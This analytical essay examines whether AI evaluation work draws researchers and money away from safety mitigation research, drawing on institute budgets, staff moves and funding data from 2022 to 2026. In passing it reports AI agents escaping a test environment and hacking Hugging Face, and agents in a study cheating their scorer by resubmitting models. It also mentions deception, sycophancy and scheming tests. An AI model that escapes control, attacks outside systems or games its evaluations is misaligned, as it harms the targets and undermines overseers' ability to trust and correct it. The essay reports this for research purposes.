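The change of American administration affected more than evaluation. The Biden administration had hired 250 AI specialists into government by October 2024 and planned to hire more than 500 others. Lawfare, a legal publication, described that effort as in jeopardy by February 2025. Someone who left the institute that winter may have been leaving government rather than evaluation, and might have stayed an evaluator if another federal agency had been hiring.

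The international mood also changed in February, when leaders met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the latest in a series that had begun as AI safety summits. Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration. The American institute's staff did not attend. An evaluator might reasonably have concluded that governments were losing interest in test results and that developing safeguards would be more useful. But evaluators in Canada or Japan could have reached the same conclusion, so the summit would distort the comparison only if it discouraged American evaluators more.

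Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for technical safety research was open in the same months. Although people in every country could apply, comparison with another institute might not fully correct for the call's effect, because someone who expects to lose her job has a stronger reason to seek a grant. A cut in 2025 could therefore have moved more people into mitigation than the same cut would in a year with less grant money, and a ratio measured in 2025 would be too high for such years.

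Company pay was another attraction. According to a job advert from the AI Security Institute, most of the institute's offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. IFP uses $195,200 as the typical salary for a technical expert at the American institute and notes that senior people would need more. When companies raise their offers, people leave both institutes, and some of them join safeguards teams. Comparing the two institutes removes this effect only if the companies recruit equally hard in both places.

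The study should follow everyone employed at the institute on a date before the changes, such as November 1, 2024, a few days before the American election. Starting on February 19, 2025 would miss everyone who had already left because they expected the changes, including the director. Those people may well have had the best job offers.

Employment rules can also affect which jobs people take next. A foreign researcher whose visa depends on her employer may have to take the first job that comes with sponsorship, which favours big companies. Officials may need permission before joining a company they used to deal with, so they might spend a few months at a university first. Following people for two years rather than one would reduce this problem. Federal probation rules create another problem, because they would have made the newest employees the easiest to dismiss. Recent arrivals have had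 less time to lose touch with their old field, so they may return to mitigation research more readily than long-serving evaluators.

### Too few people for a clear result

Even a perfect comparison may involve too few people to be conclusive. Suppose 30 evaluators leave an institute after a cut and six of them go into mitigation research, compared with three of 30 who leave an institute that had no cut. The difference is three people, any of whom might have moved because of a new manager or a partner's job in another city.

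The 95 percent confidence interval for this 10-point difference runs from about −8 to 28 points. The cut may have sent no extra people into mitigation, or it may have sent more than a quarter of the leavers there. Mislabeling one person's new job would change the estimate by more than 3 points.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 20 percent, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1²

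or 196 people. Difference-in-differences compares four percentages instead of two, so it needs more. If the other three are all 10 percent, each group needs about 340.

The American institute has never been near that size. IFP assumes that each employee costs $350,000 a year in salary and support, with further allowances for overheads, contracts and computing power. On those assumptions, $15 million pays for about 33 people. If a third of them left, the difference between 10 and 20 percent of those leaving would be about one person.

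A count also treats every move equally. Geoffrey Irving was the British institute's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began, and later became the head of the alignment organisation Resolution. His move would be one of a hundred in the table, but it may affect mitigation research more than all the others combined. He also moved from an institute that was expanding, so a researcher looking only at his career would have no reason to connect the move with a cut.

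With numbers this small, interviews are more useful than statistics. One person could speak to all 30 leavers in a month and ask what other offers they had, when they started looking and whether they would have stayed if their team had kept its budget. If six went into mitigation but five of them had accepted their new jobs before anyone mentioned cuts, the apparent effect of the cuts would largely disappear. Leavers might misremember or answer out of loyalty, but a few dated emails could confirm the order of events.

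### The expansion of American testing in 2026

A sudden expansion of evaluation would test displacement more directly than a cut would, and one may be under way in the United States. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that gave tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others, as Senator Ted Budd (2026) noted in a letter to two White House officials. In October 2026 a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the order's central idea as voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release.

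The administration has also asked Congress for $27 million for the institute in the 2027 fiscal year. IFP attributes $16 million of this to an expansion that covers rapid testing of new models and evaluations of Chinese ones. On IFP's cost assumptions, that would pay for about 35 people.

A House committee approved a bill in June to establish the institute in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising the institute's funding to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know how much the institute would need. The $100 million would pay for about 220 people, enough to make a statistical study far more realistic.

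So far the institute has gained work faster than resources. ABC News reported in November 2026 that its allocation was still $10 million a year. By then it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. One director, hired in April, lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The White House also planned to move three senior officials out of the institute, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). For the test, the expansion begins when the institute or another agency hires evaluators, which may be long after the order.

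If the institute hires 35 evaluators and the displacement ratio is 0.5, mitigation research would lose 17 or 18 people, about 3 percent of a field of 600. That loss would be too small to notice in the total, so researchers would have to trace each new evaluator's previous job and find out whether anyone filled it. If the NSA does much of the testing with its existing cybersecurity staff, the loss would probably be smaller, because few of those people would have gone into mitigation research.

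The expansion also has a confounder. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of an AI system, which then hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Obernolte cited the incident as a reason to support the institute. The incident may also have led companies to hire more people for safeguards. Evaluation and mitigation would then grow together, and the displacement ratio would look negative even if the new evaluators had left mitigation jobs. Comparing cybersecurity with biological risks might help, since the incident should have had less effect on demand for biological safeguards.

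Britain is also expanding its institute. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute's testing and research. The institute does both testing and mitigation research, so how its managers divide the money could provide evidence about displacement before anyone changes jobs. If they had a shortlist of mitigation projects ready and spent the money on testing instead, the reasons they recorded at the time would be especially valuable.

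Published research will be a poor guide to either expansion. The American institute has stopped publishing its findings, and Budd's letter refers to reports that it was told to stop. The British institute keeps much of its research private, according to The Star. The number of published tests could therefore fall even if the institutes do much more testing.

### The records a proper test would need

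The most useful record would be a monthly list of each institute's staff by team, starting well before the changes. The breakdown by team matters because the British institute also develops mitigations, so someone who left may not have been an evaluator. Monthly lists would show whether people left before the February announcements, after them or when the new remit took effect. Annual totals could miss a team that lost ten evaluators in March and replaced them by December.

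The institutes would then need to record where leavers went and what kind of work they did over the next two years. This would be a smaller version of the person-by-year data set, with a few dozen rows instead of thousands. NIST and DSIT could match the names themselves and release only the totals, but totals this small might still identify people. It would be better to give a university researcher access to the names under a confidentiality agreement.

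Vacancy records are just as important. When an evaluator leaves the institute for a safeguards team, the team's hiring records could show how long the post had been open and who the second choice was. The institute's vacancy records would show whether it cut evaluation or just took six months to replace people.

Spending figures for each programme would answer questions that the headline budgets leave open. For Britain, they would show how the £240 million is split among testing, the institute's own mitigation research and grants, and how much of the Alignment Project's funding came from partners. For the United States, they would show whether NIST's leaders had moved existing funds to the institute. IFP suggests they could, because the institute's work overlaps so much with that of NIST's information technology laboratory. If they had, the laboratory's list of cancelled projects would show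 whether any were mitigation research.

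## Sudden changes in funding and jobs, 2022 to 2026

The government institutes mostly kept their evaluators, so they provide little evidence of where researchers go when money or jobs disappear. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund and the closure of OpenAI's Superalignment team are better evidence, although they affected mitigation research and other safety work rather than evaluation. Philanthropists have since increased their giving so much that it may soon be clear whether mitigation research lacked money or researchers.

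| Event | Date | Who was affected | What displacement predicts | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the FTX Future Fund | November 2022 | People and organisations with grants paid or promised | Mitigation researchers who lost grants take evaluation jobs when they could have found other mitigation funding | ChatGPT came out in the same month |
| Closure of Superalignment | May 2024 | About 25 remaining staff, plus recent leavers | Evaluation jobs draw former members away from mitigation jobs elsewhere | OpenAI's leaders began to stress testing at the same time |
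| Growth of philanthropy | 2025 and 2026 | Safety organisations and the people they want to hire | If researchers are scarce, pay and vacancies rise, and hiring by evaluators costs mitigation research staff | AI companies want the same people |

### The FTX Future Fund

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Its charitable fund had paid out at least $18.7 million in named AI safety grants between February and August of that year, and perhaps $32 million in all. FTX failed for reasons unrelated to AI research, which makes its grantees a promising natural experiment.

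Suppose 40 mitigation researchers lost FTX grants, while 40 similar researchers kept grants from other funders. Two years later, 10 of the first group work in evaluation and 14 are still in mitigation research, compared with 4 and 26 of the second group. FTX's collapse would then have moved 6 people into evaluation and 12 out of mitigation research, so evaluation could explain at most half of the loss. It would explain none of the loss if those 6 people could not have found other mitigation jobs, because evaluation would only have kept them in AI safety.

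Nobody seems to have published a survey of where the Future Fund's grantees went after FTX collapsed. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reports that one PhD candidate had to drop out of a Cambridge programme in the philosophy of computer science because the money never came. Others had received their grants but feared having to return them. A list of grants therefore wouldn't show who had lost funding, because even people who had been paid may not have dared to spend the money.

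Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees with career transitions. At $50,000 each, that would cover 15 people. The programme was for work on global catastrophic risks in general, so some of the grantees' work probably had nothing to do with AI.

Open Philanthropy also took emergency applications from organisations that had lost FTX money, but applied a higher bar, according to Longterm Wiki. Researchers who already depended on Open Philanthropy suddenly had to compete with FTX's former grantees, so some of them may also have lost funding because of the collapse. This makes them an unreliable comparison group, even though they are the most obvious one.

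ChatGPT came out 19 days after the bankruptcy filing. It would have affected people in both groups, but perhaps not equally, because those who had lost their grants were looking for work just as interest in testing AI models took off. But evaluation organisations could not have hired many of them at first. ARC Evals was tiny and the other main organisations didn't exist yet, so a grantee who needed a salary in January 2023 most likely found it somewhere else.

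FTX's collapse is more useful as a warning against using 2022 as a baseline. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, got $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy and $6.6 million from FTX that year. In 2023 it got $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy and nothing from FTX. Its new grants from the two funders fell by $12 million as evaluation was taking off, and the loss of FTX funding accounted for 55 percent of that fall. Anyone who assumes that mitigation research would otherwise have kept its 2022 funding will wrongly blame evaluation for the loss of the FTX money.

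### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research, a change that had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

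The team's best-known project was mitigation research. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a strong model on labels from a much weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than they are. On language tasks, the strong model typically closed about half of the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own best. With an extra training term that encouraged confident answers, it closed nearly 80 percent.

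OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got close to that amount and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. One of his sources said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year or a small amount followed by a large one. When the team closed, mitigation research therefore lost the work the team would have done with its actual allocation, which was much less than a fifth of the company's computing power.

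Commercial work is a more likely cause of the team's shortage of computing power than testing. Leike blamed "shiny products", and nothing in Kahn's account suggests that the missing computing power went to evaluators. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman did answer Leike's criticisms with a plan that put much more weight on testing current models than on theories about future ones, but one source said the shortage went back to the team's first days.

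If researchers who lose mitigation jobs tend to become evaluators, some of evaluation's growth is an effect of mitigation's decline, and career records that show people moving between them will exaggerate displacement. The moves that are easiest to trace don't follow this pattern:

- Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to "continue the superalignment mission", Fortune (2024) reported. His new team's topics included weak-to-strong generalization.
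- John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who worked on alignment outside the team, also went to Anthropic for alignment research. He had left by February 2025 for a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, according to Fortune (2025).
- Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, as his speaker biography for Izmailov (2025), in *Keynote 6*, records. He is now also an assistant professor at New York University.
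- Collin Burns went to Anthropic and came closest to evaluation two years later, when the Commerce Department picked him to run the US institute.

Even the last case is hard to code. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes Burns as a director whom the administration pushed out after four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department chose someone else while he was still being onboarded. A data set with one row per year might count him as an evaluator for 2026 or leave him out of evaluation.

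These researchers are famous and have plenty of offers, so their choices may not be typical. Even if four leavers picked at random had all avoided evaluation, the share of all leavers who became evaluators could still be as high as 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The weak-to-strong paper provides a better sample because it listed its twelve authors five months before the closure. At least seven of them have left OpenAI. Someone could trace all twelve in an afternoon or two, then do the same for a similar paper from a company that kept its team.

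The people who stayed at OpenAI are harder to track. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there until April 2024, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16, and that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar work. According to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, OpenAI's safety teams by 2025 included Alignment and Preparedness, the team that tests for dangerous capabilities, but none was a named successor to Superalignment. A researcher who went from Superalignment to Preparedness would have moved from mitigation to evaluation without changing employer.

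Superalignment's closure cannot explain much of the growth in evaluation. If all 14 people who left had become evaluators, they would have filled about one in seven of the roughly 100 posts that McAleese counted at METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute in 2025. All three organisations were also hiring before the closure.

### The growth of philanthropic funding

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025. The 2025 figure rises to about $400 million if all public grants from its AI and catastrophic risk funds are included. With the other main philanthropic funders, the total is roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, though these sums count some money twice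 because funders give to one another.

If a lack of money held mitigation research back, that research should now grow without evaluation shrinking. So far, the biggest grants are consistent with this. Besides the $160 million for the alignment organisation Resolution, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which will spend part of its grant on benchmarks.

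But if the number of researchers hardly changes, extra funding can raise their pay rather than the amount of research they do. Most research spending goes to salaries, so employers with more money bid against one another for the same people. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found from American wage data that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research such spending buys may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

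How the money divides depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is a constant ε and total spending on researchers is multiplied by g, then

number of researchers is multiplied by g^(ε / (1 + ε))

pay is multiplied by g^(1 / (1 + ε))

For a doubling of spending, this gives:

| Elasticity of supply | Increase in researchers | Increase in pay |
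|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 68% | 19% |

Higher pay can displace mitigation research even if no funder cuts its grants. For example, a safeguards group with a fixed $10 million for salaries could employ 50 people at $200,000 each. If new money for evaluation raised pay by 19 percent, the group could employ only 42. Goolsbee found the same kind of harm to firms that got no federal money but had to pay the higher wages. This loss would not show up in a count of grants, because the group would still receive $10 million.

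In the extreme case where the supply of safety researchers is fixed, every new evaluator has to come from other safety work. If that work is all mitigation research, the displacement ratio is 1 however much money arrives. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market*, argued for increasing the number of scientists instead of just the demand for them. For a safety funder, that would mean training more researchers alongside any expansion of evaluation.

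### Signs of a shortage of people

The available pay data are weak. OrbytJobs' *State of AI Salaries* (2026), from a commercial job site, puts pay growth at 8 percent a year across 134 AI roles and 10 percent for AI research scientists, the fastest of any role. A separate OrbytJobs estimate (2026) puts average pay for AI safety researchers in the United States at $195,000, but includes no earlier figure for comparison.

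The figures for grants and pay can't reliably show how scarce safety researchers are. If spending on them had tripled while their pay rose by 10 percent, the elasticity would be about 10, and they would hardly be scarce. But organisations haven't yet spent most of the 2026 grants, and the 10 percent covers all AI research scientists, whose pay depends far more on AI companies than on charities. If pay at safety organisations does jump, the companies may well be the cause. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to consider bigger budgets for "higher salaries to compete for top talent", which suggests that it already sees pay as an obstacle.

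The best evidence for a shortage concerns senior people. People interviewed by MATS Research in late 2025 said that technical organisations lacked supervisors even when they had funding. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations hire people who need little supervision and turn away promising beginners. Beginners are plentiful. The Federation of American Scientists had 3,700 applicants for its 2026 fellowship (*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*), though that fellowship is in policy.

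The supply of junior researchers therefore seems elastic and the supply of senior researchers inelastic, a difference that an average salary would hide. A widening gap between senior and junior pay would be a better sign of Goolsbee's mechanism.

A shortage of supervisors could push the displacement ratio above 1. Suppose a senior researcher who supervises four juniors leaves a safeguards team to run tests on her own. If nobody can replace her and the juniors leave the field, mitigation research loses five people and evaluation gains one. But if Hobbhahn is right that newcomers can contribute early in evaluation, an evaluation team may need fewer supervisors than a safeguards team of the same size.

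MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and doesn't say whether the shortage was worse in mitigation than in evaluation. It also found that some larger organisations had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits. Those limits could leave mitigation posts unfilled even if senior researchers were plentiful and evaluation had never grown.

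Vacancies are ambiguous for a similar reason. Muehlhauser writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient Giving routinely hires fewer grantmakers than it planned, and that it extended a deadline in May 2026 because too few people had applied. One commenter estimated that the field already had one grantmaker for every 28 people working in it and doubted that it needed many more. Another complained that safety organisations advertise a shortage and then reject nearly everyone. A post can stay empty because there are no suitable candidates or because the employer's standards are very high, and more money might not fill it in either case.

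Redwood's new grant offers a direct test of whether mitigation research was limited mainly by money or by a shortage of experienced people. Half of the $35 million a year would pay for 50 staff at $350,000 each, the figure IFP uses for the US institute. McAleese counted 10 people at Redwood in 2025. If Redwood grows that much with recruits from outside AI safety, money was the main constraint. If it stays small, pays much more or hires mostly from other safeguards teams, the main constraint was the shortage of experienced people. A larger grant also can't replace the time that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent helping to investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which is closer to evaluation than to mitigation research.

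Competition for people may soon get much tougher. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If 1 percent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

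Testing whether demand for evaluators is raising mitigation researchers' pay would require data on salaries, job offers and refusals from both kinds of team, by seniority, from 2022 onwards. Goolsbee's comparison between specialties suggests how to use that data. If evaluation teams are bidding researchers away, pay should rise faster for safety researchers whose skills suit evaluation than for those whose skills don't, and safeguards teams should lose more candidates to evaluation teams than to AI companies' product teams.

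## Whether evaluation results lead to more mitigation research

Tracing people and money can show which mitigation research stopped because its staff or funding went to evaluation, but not whether the resulting evaluations later brought other people and money into mitigation, as Nadeau expects. The net displacement ratio includes both effects.

In the earlier example, the boom added 90 evaluators and mitigation research lost 45 people, so the direct ratio is 0.5. Suppose funders and companies later respond to test results by hiring 60 mitigation researchers who would otherwise have worked in other fields. Mitigation research then has 15 more people than it would have had without the boom, and the net ratio is (45 − 60) / 90, or about −0.17. If 15 of the 60 would have joined mitigation research anyway, the net ratio is 0.

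Timing matters too. If the 45 leave immediately and the 60 arrive three years later, mitigation research loses 135 person-years before it gains anything. At a net gain of 15 people, making up the loss takes another nine years.

Evaluation could also help mitigation research without adding researchers. If better tests made the 300 remaining mitigation researchers 15 percent more productive, they would do as much work as the original 345.

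### Results that persuade funders and companies

Researchers could measure this effect by listing dated decisions to expand mitigation and any test results the decision-makers cited. OpenAI made such a decision in 2026, after tests showed that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human guidance. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also gives the test result as the reason for the stronger safeguards.

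Some of this work went beyond switching on existing filters. OpenAI used new techniques to train Astra to refuse requests for hacking help, even when users tried to get round its refusals. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of such requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

But the test result wasn't the only possible cause. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern, preliminary evidence about Astra and the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the company's shift of resources towards safety to a model's escape from its test environment. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking a hacking test at the time, so evaluation did contribute, but through an accident rather than a test result.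 OpenAI had also strengthened its hacking safeguards with each launch since February, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI decided later in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. That decision belongs on the list only if OpenAI then put more work into mitigation, since a company can also respond to a poor safety result by moving on to its next model.

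*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to block or postpone a model. OpenAI's decisions about Astra don't refute this, because they were voluntary and the company relied heavily on its own tests. If only in-house tests change companies' plans, researchers who left mitigation for METR or a government institute may have produced no gain to offset the loss of their mitigation work.

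A list of evaluations that led to mitigation research would also exaggerate the effect of evaluation. A better method would be to take all the test results from a given period and check what happened after each. Suppose 10 of 40 alarming results are followed by a new mitigation project within a year, and so are 6 of 40 reassuring results for similar models. The alarming results then account for only about 4 of the 10 projects.

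Evaluators can also attract money for reasons other than their test results. OpenAI contributed to the UK institute's Alignment Project, but neither OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* nor the British government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, cites a particular result. OpenAI's reasons include the institute's working grant process and its large pool of reviewed proposals. A list of funding decisions that cite results would omit this contribution.

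### Benchmarks as tests for new methods

Mitigation researchers need a way to test whether a new method works, and an evaluator may already have built a suitable benchmark. Citations are a weak measure of this benefit because authors often cite a benchmark only as background. It is better to count how many mitigation papers test their methods on someone else's benchmark, and how many use the scores to choose between methods.

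In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used benchmarks in this way on a large scale. They had AI agents search for ways to mitigate ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method. After an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the model.

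Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so they had to find methods that helped on every benchmark. A method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 40 percent but a geometric mean of zero.

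Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the agents' top method raised performance on the hidden benchmark above the original model's. The improvements carried over to larger models.

An evaluator can improve the mitigation methods that a search produces by adding a second or third independent test, even if the first test was already good. When a team of agents optimised for a single benchmark on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, its best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2 percent on a second benchmark and −12 percent on a third, where the model got worse. Single benchmarks for harmful requests also rewarded models for refusing harmless ones.

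The study also depended heavily on recent evaluation work. Of the 29 papers that Chen and colleagues cite as sources for their benchmarks, 25 date from 2023 or later. The researchers could have written some of the tests themselves, so this doesn't prove that the remedies required the recent growth in evaluation research. Mitigation research gained the time they saved by using existing tests, plus any improvement in the methods.

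The study provides little evidence about evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which are a large part of the work at METR and the government institutes. Its benchmarks measure model behavior, such as whether a model lies under pressure. A mitigation researcher can try to raise a model's honesty score, but a developer may not want to lower a model's score on finding software flaws, because the same skill helps people fix them. Capability tests can sometimes guide mitigation directly, as when researchers try to erase a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Open Philanthropy's $25 million benchmark call excluded tests of refusal and alignment, so it didn't fund the kind of benchmark that Chen and colleagues mostly used.

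### Evaluators who move into mitigation

Evaluation could also be a way into mitigation research for people from other fields. Measuring this requires knowing the order in which each person held their jobs, which a data set with one row per person per year would record.

Career records need to cover what people did before they became evaluators. A biologist who becomes an evaluator and then develops safeguards may be a gain for mitigation research, but someone who returns to mitigation after working in evaluation only ends a temporary loss. Geoffrey Irving's move from the UK institute to the alignment organisation Resolution is hard to count as a gain because he had already led teams at AI companies.

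*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* mentions two cofounders of Apollo Research who left for Goodfire, an interpretability company. Their move is also a poor example, since interpretability research is not necessarily mitigation research.

Someone who moves from evaluation to mitigation research might have gone into mitigation anyway. If 12 of 100 biologists who became evaluators later go into mitigation research, and so do 5 of 100 similar biologists who narrowly missed an evaluation job, evaluation accounts for about 7 of the 12 moves.

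### Did the results make the difference?

A company may cite a test result as the reason for a safeguard it had already planned. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against helping people make biological weapons, before it had determined whether the model needed them. The model had done better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on related tests. But Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had decided on the protections after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly because that model had shown some improvement on such tests and partly to get practice with the safeguards.

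The research began even earlier. Anthropic published its main new safeguard, a set of classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, in January 2025, the month before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. The results for Claude Opus 4 therefore can't have caused that research, although the expectation of such results, or the company's responsible scaling policy, might have. Project plans from before each result would help separate these explanations. If a safeguards team had planned to grow to 20 people and reached 26 after an alarming result, the result could explain the extra 6 but probably not the first 20.

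Benchmarks may also move mitigation researchers towards problems that are easy to score. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already covered, and warn that agents have nothing to optimise for when a failure has no benchmark. Suppose a new benchmark raises the number of researchers working on sycophancy from 10 to 25, while the number working on a problem without a benchmark falls from 30 to 20. Mitigation research as a whole has then gained only 5 people.

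A higher score may not mean that a model is safer. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with models' general capabilities and with the computing power used in training, so a model can improve on them just by becoming more capable. Yu and colleagues found that most benchmarks also ignore how severe a failure is, so a researcher could raise a score by fixing many trivial failures while leaving a few dangerous ones.

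Mayne argues in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that poor evaluations can also send resources to the wrong problem. Mayne thinks evaluations should first establish which threats are possible, then estimate how severe each one is, so that funders can put money where it helps most. Severity depends on how often a model would misbehave in real use and how much harm it would do. If a test seems to show a model scheming against its makers when the model is only following instructions, funders may spend too much on scheming and too little on other threats.

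One reply is that frightening demonstrations bring new money into AI safety. Mayne expects these demonstrations to add more resources than they misdirect, but objects that they damage the field's credibility, that the new money is slow to move to other threats, and that bad tests make progress harder to measure. Incentives may also favour such demonstrations. Leicht points out that a headline about a model misbehaving is almost as good if the model misbehaves 1 percent of the time as if it misbehaves 50 percent of the time.

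Mitigation research can therefore do less good even when the displacement ratio is negative. Suppose a misleading test attracts 10 new mitigation researchers to a minor problem and moves 30 existing ones there from a serious problem. If work on the minor problem is worth a quarter as much, the newcomers add the equivalent of 2.5 researchers on the serious problem, but the moves subtract 22.5, for a net loss of 20 even though the field has 10 more people.

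### An experiment with budgets

An experiment could test the first step, from a result to a spending decision, more directly. Researchers would ask funders and research managers to divide $10 million after reading about an invented AI model. A random third would see an alarming test result, a third a reassuring one and a third no result. The average allocations, in millions of dollars, might look like this:

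| Result shown | Mitigation research | Evaluation | Existing safeguards | Work outside AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Reassuring | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Alarming | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The alarming result adds $1 million to mitigation research, but the reassuring one removes $0.4 million. If a quarter of real results are alarming and the rest are reassuring, the average effect is 0.25 × 1.0 − 0.75 × 0.4, or −$0.05 million. Evaluation would then slightly reduce spending on mitigation research, even though every alarming result increased it. An experiment without the "none" group would not detect this reduction.

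The researchers could also vary how well the test was designed and how often the model misbehaved. If managers budgeted as much for mitigation after a badly designed test as after a good one, that would support Mayne's worry. If they budgeted almost as much when the model misbehaved 1 percent of the time as when it did so 50 percent of the time, Leicht's point about headlines would apply to budgets too.

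If allocations to mitigation have a standard deviation of $2 million, detecting a difference of $1 million with 80 percent probability requires about 63 people per group, or 189 across three groups. There may not be that many senior funders and managers in AI safety. Giving each person several invented models with different evaluation results would reduce the number needed.

People asked to divide a hypothetical budget after seeing evaluation results may be more generous than they would be with real money, or may guess what the researchers hope to find. A funder could make the choices more realistic by setting aside a small real budget and promising to spend it as one randomly chosen participant decides. The results would then have to be genuine ones from a real model, with participants randomly assigned which of them to see before choosing. But a single session still couldn't show whether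 managers stop reacting after years of alarming results, or whether suitable people would apply for the new mitigation jobs.

### When AI agents do the research

A shortage of researchers may also stop limiting mitigation research. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent's use of its AI model, compared with $150 an hour for the experienced researchers they hired to propose methods. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures that had human proposals. The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise about 150 methods per failure, while the researchers had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results. Even so, if an agent can do a mitigation researcher's work this cheaply, losing a researcher to evaluation matters less.

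A shortage of good tests could then limit progress more than a shortage of mitigation researchers. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Under that arrangement, someone who leaves mitigation to build a reliable test for a neglected failure could increase the total amount of mitigation research, though agents may soon build many of the tests too.

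Evaluation and mitigation research could compete for scarce computing power even if neither had trouble hiring. Training 150 small models for half an hour each takes about 75 chip-hours. In a larger experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 12 agents eight chips each for a week, or about 16,000 chip-hours.

Research that is hard to score would still be short of experienced people. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to open-ended work, where an agent's mistakes could go unnoticed. Even on tasks with clear scores, their monitor caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same model, which could score higher by chance.

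Even if evaluation drew researchers away from mitigation in 2023, automation may make their absence matter less now. For example, if agents can now find a good remedy for sycophancy in two days, it may matter little that nobody developed one three years ago. Lasting losses are more likely in areas without good tests, where agents can't easily make up for the missing work.
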